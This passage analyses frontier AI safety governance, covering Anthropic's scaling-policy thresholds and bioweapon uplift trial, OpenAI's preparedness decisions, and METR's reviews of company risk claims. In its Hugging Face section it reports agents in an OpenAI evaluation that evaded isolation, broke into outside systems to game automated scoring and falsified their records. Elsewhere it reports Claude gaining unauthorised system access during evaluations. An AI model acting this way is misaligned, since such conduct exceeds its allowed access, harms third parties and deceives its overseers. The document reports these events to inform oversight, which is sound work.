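The policy also required Anthropic to apply the higher level to any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. This is a default assumption like those in the Red Book, and it is cautious because missing evidence counts against the model. The policy did not put a number on "sufficiently far". The first version had called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold, but Anthropic dropped this in October 2024 because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

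At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

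### The uplift trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran uplift trials as well as question sets, because an attacker without the model still has the internet. It reported the trial for Claude Opus 4 in the system card, the safety report it released with the model in May 2025.

Anthropic recruited participants through two outside contractors and formed groups of 8 to 10. Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also used a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

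The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42% ± 11%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Anthropic's analysis of the threat had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

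The error ranges support that judgment. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only 7 points above the Opus 4 group's score. The uplift would also have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5%. Anthropic did not explain what the ± figures mean, but the 95% range for the uplift includes 2.8 under all three likely interpretations. By a standard approximation, that range is about 1.8 to 3.6 if the figures are standard deviations among nine participants, 1.4 to 4.4 if they are already 95% intervals, and 0.8 to 7.6 if they are standard errors.

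The upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. If the control group scores 25%, even perfect plans from everyone else would give only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. On this reading, the trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could not have shown that a model was seriously dangerous.

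The 2.8 threshold depends on a value judgment about how much risk to accept. Anthropic did not publish the analysis behind the number, or the probability and scale of harm that it considered acceptable. It acknowledged that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. It considered the threshold conservative because written plans are a weak proxy for a real attempt, which also depends on practical skill, materials and persistence. The trial probably overstates the danger by not testing for practical skill and access to materials, but it could also understate the danger because a real attacker can persist for longer than two days.

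### Better ways to measure uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. It calls for at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. For Opus 4, Anthropic didn't describe a model-alone condition, so readers can't tell whether participants worked well with the model or mostly copied its output.

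The paper's statistical advice is more important. Researchers in most fields take more care to avoid false alarms than missed effects, but here a missed effect could be catastrophic. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want each trial to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. They also want evaluators to stop treating "no significant difference" as reassurance, and to call a model safe only if they can show that its uplift lies within limits they chose beforehand.

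The trial of Opus 4 was far too small for this. If the measured uplift were again 2.53, Anthropic would have needed about 80 people in each group to conclude with 95% confidence that the true uplift was below 2.8. If the true uplift were 2.53, a trial would need about 330 people in each group to have a 95% chance of reaching that conclusion. Both figures assume that the ± figures are standard deviations, which is the most favourable reading. A large AI company could afford trials of this size, but recruiting and grading so many people for every new model would be slow. As a partial solution, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using data from past trials to predict uplift from cheap question sets, and running new trials only for spot checks and worrying predictions. This would work only as long as the relationship between question sets and uplift still held for new models.

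The paper also recommends the ratio as the main measure, which is harder to accept. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% is an uplift of 5. A rise from 25% to 100% is an uplift of only 4, but it adds far more successful attackers if the same number of people try. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. The paper reasonably treats that case as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial it could also happen by luck. Trials should report both the ratio and the difference, along with how many people might plausibly make the attempt.

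### Why Anthropic applied the protections

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier in 2025, Anthropic had already decided to use stronger protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, so the trial did not trigger the decision. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them. The tests of Opus 4 could have shown that ASL-3 was unnecessary, but did not.

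The other biology results were mixed, as Anthropic's system card shows. The table compares the two models that Anthropic released together.

| Test | Line that Anthropic set | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more is serious | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
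| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Safeguards applied | | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold meant to rule ASL-3 in, but Anthropic concluded only that the result increased its concern. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range on both tasks. That range called for further evaluation, and Anthropic noted that the model was still below the upper threshold. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 partly because Deloitte's specialists, who had tested the models for three days, found no significant increase in danger. They found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, but it also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

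Both models beat the experts' average on the virology questions with images, and so reached Anthropic's threshold for that test. Anthropic called the test "saturated" and set the result aside because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* uses "saturated" for tests on which models score close to perfect, and treats this test as an exception to the trend. Anthropic's position is coherent, because a test meant to clear weak models is no longer useful once every model passes the threshold. But beating experts at virology is hardly reassuring, and a company that discards a test after its models pass the threshold needs to replace it with a harder one.

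None of these readings is unreasonable. They are judgments like those pathologists made about borderline tumours in the dioxin study, and a different team could have put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 as well.

The protections also had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic added separate AI models, called classifiers, that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help with biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards, and put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. According to Anthropic, the classifiers moderately increased computing use and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic could remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

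A precaution that requires so little is worth taking even if the danger is fairly unlikely, as in the example of the 60 attempts. But Anthropic could still sell the model, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do if the only adequate precaution were to withhold its best product.

Anthropic had also made ASL-3 slightly easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the people its security had to stop. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic argues that a jailbreak is more likely than theft to give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal the weights. This argument about the threat is plausible, but Anthropic made the change shortly before it had to meet the standard. A few weeks earlier it had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at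 the level below. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

### OpenAI's "High" designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar threshold. A model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats (quoted in Vaccaro et al.). "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices could have done without the model, so the threshold is about uplift.

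In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

OpenAI had less direct evidence about uplift than Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Without such a trial, OpenAI's caution was sensible, but outsiders had no uplift figure to compare with its threshold, not even one as uncertain as Anthropic's 2.53.

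### What the companies' reports leave out

Outsiders can check a company's judgment only if its reports describe the tests properly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three researchers settled the disagreements. Afterwards, they gave each company a chance to object.

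At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-described test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23, compared with 11 of the 20 that applied to OpenAI's best and 5 of 19 for Google's.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, or specific conditions under which the company would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for a precautionary decision, because almost any result is compatible with "we can't rule it out" unless the company says in advance what would rule it out. Anthropic published thresholds for most of its tests, but not how it would weigh conflicting results.

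Small choices in test design can also hide a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a set of virology questions that asked for one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which wrote the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Three months later, OpenAI began treating a model as High.

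Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

The comparison has limits. Two of the three researchers work at GovAI, and at least one of them helped write the standard they applied, which did not exist when the companies published their reports. The comparison also leaves out uplift trials and expert red-teaming, so it does not cover the trial of Opus 4. Nor does a good report show that the test itself was good. Still, the companies could easily fix the omissions in their reports, and most have little to do with secrecy. For example, publishing one harmless sample question would give an attacker nothing useful.

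### The policy after February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old version committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

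Anthropic also stopped attaching a fixed list of safeguards to each future threshold. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It did promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons.

Opinions on the rewrite were divided. GovAI thought it was better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Both sides have a point, since a promise that a company will abandon under pressure is worth less than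 it appears, but the people who relied on it could not have known that.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, for defensive work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was a more drastic step than ASL-3 had been, and none of the policy's capability thresholds required it. The thresholds cover known and new biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The version of the policy that took effect on 2 April made explicit that Anthropic could hold back a model even when not required to.

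The Mythos decision is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for safety. It also shows the value of leaving room for judgment, since a company that followed only its written thresholds would have had no reason to restrict the model. But because the restriction wasn't based on a threshold, there was no published condition for ending it. Anthropic chose who could use the model, and the companies it left out had no rule to appeal to.

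### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's most difficult threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of improving models, every other danger could arrive sooner. The threshold has changed repeatedly:

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into fully automating entry-level research work and dramatically accelerating progress |
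| February 2026 | Rewrote it around fitting two years of AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | Specified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Specified that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI |

Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The current policy has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic now meets the policy's threshold if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles in a way that plausibly comes in large part from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

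Because progress compounds, doubling its pace squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold.

The policy applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" such a doubling. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, to announce that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through three versions of the filing. The October version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had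 happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred.

Anthropic's system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before the November amendment. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this judgment is compatible with the amendment, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is going.

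A good argument for acting on a forecast is that measurements of progress come from finished models, so by the time they show a doubling, the research that caused it is over. A threshold that required an observed doubling would take effect too late for the danger it was meant to address. This is the evidence dilemma within a single company, and Anthropic chose to act early.

Outsiders can't check the forecast, though. According to Zinner, Anthropic does not specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. In an August report, the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and the evaluator METR, which saw the private version, thought the public one understated it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The main audience seems to have been investors, who can sue over misleading filings, although the forecast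 affects many more people.

The consequences are also uncertain. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for trouble, and more systematic checks of its models' behaviour. The policy does not require Anthropic to slow down unilaterally. It requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. The wording is unclear about whether any existing model counts as "highly capable" if the threshold is met by expected progress.

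### Precaution or a movable line

Supporters of these decisions can argue that the companies handled uncertainty correctly. The tests could not settle whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would help a novice, so the companies compared the two possible errors and guarded against the worse one, which is similar to Rudner's reasoning. They also acted against their immediate interests, since safeguards cost money and annoy some customers. Repeatedly rewriting the thresholds can also be a sign of learning. Anthropic admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and keeping a badly written threshold for consistency would not make a company safer.

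Critics can reply that these decisions were discretionary and could as easily have gone the other way. Anthropic set the 2.8 threshold, ran the trial, and decided that 2.53 was too close but that 55% and 63.5% were not. It set aside a test that its models had passed, narrowed a security standard just before having to meet it, and replaced a research threshold that it was finding hard to rule out. It explained each change, but nobody outside the company could block any of them.

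The record doesn't support the stronger accusation that Anthropic moves its thresholds whenever a model gets close. It tightened the conditions of the research threshold in July and then declared it met in November. Its decisions on Opus 4 and Mythos were both more cautious than its written thresholds required. But where Anthropic declared a threshold met, or acted as if it had been, its policy still allowed it to continue. In February, it gave up the commitment that might have forced it to stop unilaterally. The evidence fits a company that is sincerely cautious as long as caution doesn't stop it from competing.

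Credibility depends less on whether a company uses its discretion sincerely than on whether outsiders can tell. Preregistering the tests would help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes keep a secure register where companies record their methods before a trial, with independent reviewers and no public release of dangerous details. An evaluator who had recorded in advance what an uplift of 2.53 would mean could not choose an interpretation after seeing the result.

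Preregistration would not settle where the threshold should be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a regulator might limit how much a model may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Evaluators would then work out which capabilities would raise that probability beyond the limit.

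Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for such a limit to decide releases by itself. They want companies to use it mainly to set capability thresholds, and to base decisions on those thresholds. Even so, the debate over Opus 4 would have been better if Anthropic had published the risk it considered acceptable, because critics could have argued about that number separately from whether an uplift of 2.8 would exceed it.

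According to the paper, regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds because the public bears the risk. Companies would lose that role, but they would also have a new reason to produce low risk estimates. A company that expected to exceed a one-in-a-million limit could lower its estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which is much harder to check than a test score. A public limit therefore requires someone outside the company who can see the evidence behind the estimate.

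## METR's reviews of company risk claims

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the outsider that has seen most of the companies' evidence. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it also works with government testing bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Its policy is to take no payment from companies for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. METR has no legal powers, so a company decides whether to give it access, what to show it and, to a large extent, what it may publish. The company also sets the threshold and decides what to do about the result.

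### When the tests run out

METR still tests models itself, but its tests are no longer hard enough. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that METR had never seen a public model solve. METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper bound this way without writing more hard tasks.

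For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model for 10 business days to run a few tests of its own (METR, 2026), which left little time for elicitation. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

As models become too capable for its tests to measure, METR spends more of its effort judging whether a company's evidence supports the company's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR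 would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

### Misalignment risk at Anthropic

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

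Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on several claims. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It says a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through its behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to discover. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

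Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore won't hold for long, because the limits of this year's model won't protect against next year's, as strong safeguards might.

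The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public knows from the review that the omission made the monitoring look better, but doesn't know by how much.

Anthropic's veto also limits what readers can infer from a favourable review, even if the reviewers are honest. Suppose a reviewer would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If a company quietly hired three such reviewers, working independently, and published only favourable reviews, it would have at least one to publish for 49% of dangerous models (1 − 0.8³). Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but outsiders could rule it out only if companies announced every review when they commissioned it.

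### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

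METR published its findings on 5 November, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

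| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR suggested that the 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It also guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The guess about AI's share matters because Anthropic's threshold depends partly on what caused the acceleration.

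Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a good reason if faster progress is itself the danger. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

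METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR used the same access to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

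The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version expressed less certainty. The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

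The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. In Anthropic's example, a doubled pace brings a yearly gain of 81-fold, and a pace of 1.97 would bring about 76-fold. METR's later range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to yearly gains of 17-fold to 729-fold. Such evidence could not show whether the true figure was above or below two, and the public report did not mention this uncertainty.

Anthropic's sentence matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But a company that sets a threshold at two and reports only that it is below two leaves out its uncertainty in the one place where that uncertainty could affect a decision. METR found the problem only because it had read both versions.

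### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's August investigation concerned harm that had already happened in July, when agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered it.

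OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company over three visits. Only one visit was planned, but OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about the data and then to give them a fuller set. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

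METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that an unintended flaw in the test made impossible, and the attack grew out of their joint efforts to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

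The agents also looked for ways to falsify their records, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check those records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is an unusual problem for an investigator, since the transcripts were also METR's main evidence of what the agents had done.

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days. Even if they had done nothing else, each would have had to finish about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's data also missed a small part of the relevant activity. The investigators found some errors only because they went back. On the third visit, for example, they learned that a term in the messages that they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name, usually that of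 one of the main organisers.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR could not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned remedies. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm the claims in it. METR's report describes how the agents behaved, but does not show whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack or has fixed the cause. California's lawsuit over the break-in may now examine those questions.

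OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over a hundred. METR paraphrased others. It reported that, except where noted, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions.

METR also disclosed that it took no money but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and it acknowledges that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive findings. Few evaluators admit to this kind of influence, but readers can't tell which sentences it changed.

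Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the reviewers start work. After the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which the company noticed only while preparing material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

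### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no further details.

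Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said the company had not explained further. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

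Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared or exactly what the policies said, so they can't judge who is right. Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company had good reason to protect. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose work it finds inconvenient. OpenAI has a real interest in confidentiality, and METR benefits from confidentiality too, because companies would show evaluators much less if they expected leaks.

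The dismissals could weaken future reviews, whatever the reason for them. METR needed OpenAI's staff to explain how they had assembled the data, and employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less. Before work starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may discuss and through which channel. An outside arbiter could settle disputes over whether someone told the reviewers too much, so that the company is not the only judge.

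OpenAI did not stop METR from publishing criticism. Later in October, METR and Redwood reported that a three-week exercise had found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

### How independent is METR?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to that of employees. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre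 that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

The banking comparison is weak on the most important point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while an AI company can dismiss METR. The accusation that METR is too close to the companies it reviews is harder to assess. METR bluntly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, October and November, which a captured reviewer probably wouldn't have done. But each time it also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The risk may really have been low, and we can't tell from the record so far what would happen if METR concluded that a company should stop.

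*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, would make the depth of such reviews easier to compare. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information is not enough, because some details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation. They want outside auditors to have deep, secure access, and they define four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

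METR's 2026 reviews fell far short of the highest level of assurance. In October it read one document, and in November it relied on eleven weeks of access that Anthropic could restrict. METR said in 2025 that its practices then would not withstand a developer that tried to game a review. Publishing a level with each review would show officials that "METR agreed" meant something different in October than in November. However, auditors could provide a high level of assurance, which shows the public how closely they looked, and still publish only their verdict.

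### Private evidence and public trust

Thorsten Holz, a computer security researcher, argued in *Science* in August 2026 that outsiders cannot reproduce the key findings. METR's work that year includes two examples. No outsider can rerun the Hugging Face incident, because the main model was an unreleased prototype. Someone checking the acceleration at Anthropic with only public models could reach a different answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' results can be read as one jump and otherwise steady progress, a reading that the internal models' results rule out.

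Publishing evidence would help even where nobody can repeat the work. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, made this case in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), before METR published its acceleration assessment. Cotra accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If the evidence is public, other companies can learn from it, scientists with different incentives can interpret it, and everyone can see which evaluators are good.

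By this standard, the Hugging Face report did fairly well, although METR did not publish its code or its analysis prompts. The acceleration assessment did badly. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Other experts might interpret that evidence differently, as the pathologists did with the rat-liver slides, but METR is the only outside team to have published an interpretation.

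Refusing such terms would have been worse, because without private access the public would have only Anthropic's statement that the acceleration was below two, and no warning about Anthropic's monitoring. An evaluator that insisted on publishing everything would probably see much less. A regulator can use METR's conclusions as a warning and as a guide to what to ask for next, but they are a weak basis for clearing a model, because the company under review controls METR's access and the public can't examine METR's reasons.

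A regulator could review the evidence in confidence, which would avoid the strongest objection to publication, that rivals would learn from it. Drug companies already give the FDA data that their competitors never see. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and says Congress should want to see METR's full report. A government body with a standing right to the evidence would be better than a single subpoena. It could give the unredacted material to a second team that had not seen METR's conclusions, and publish whether the two teams agreed.

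## The UK AI Security Institute

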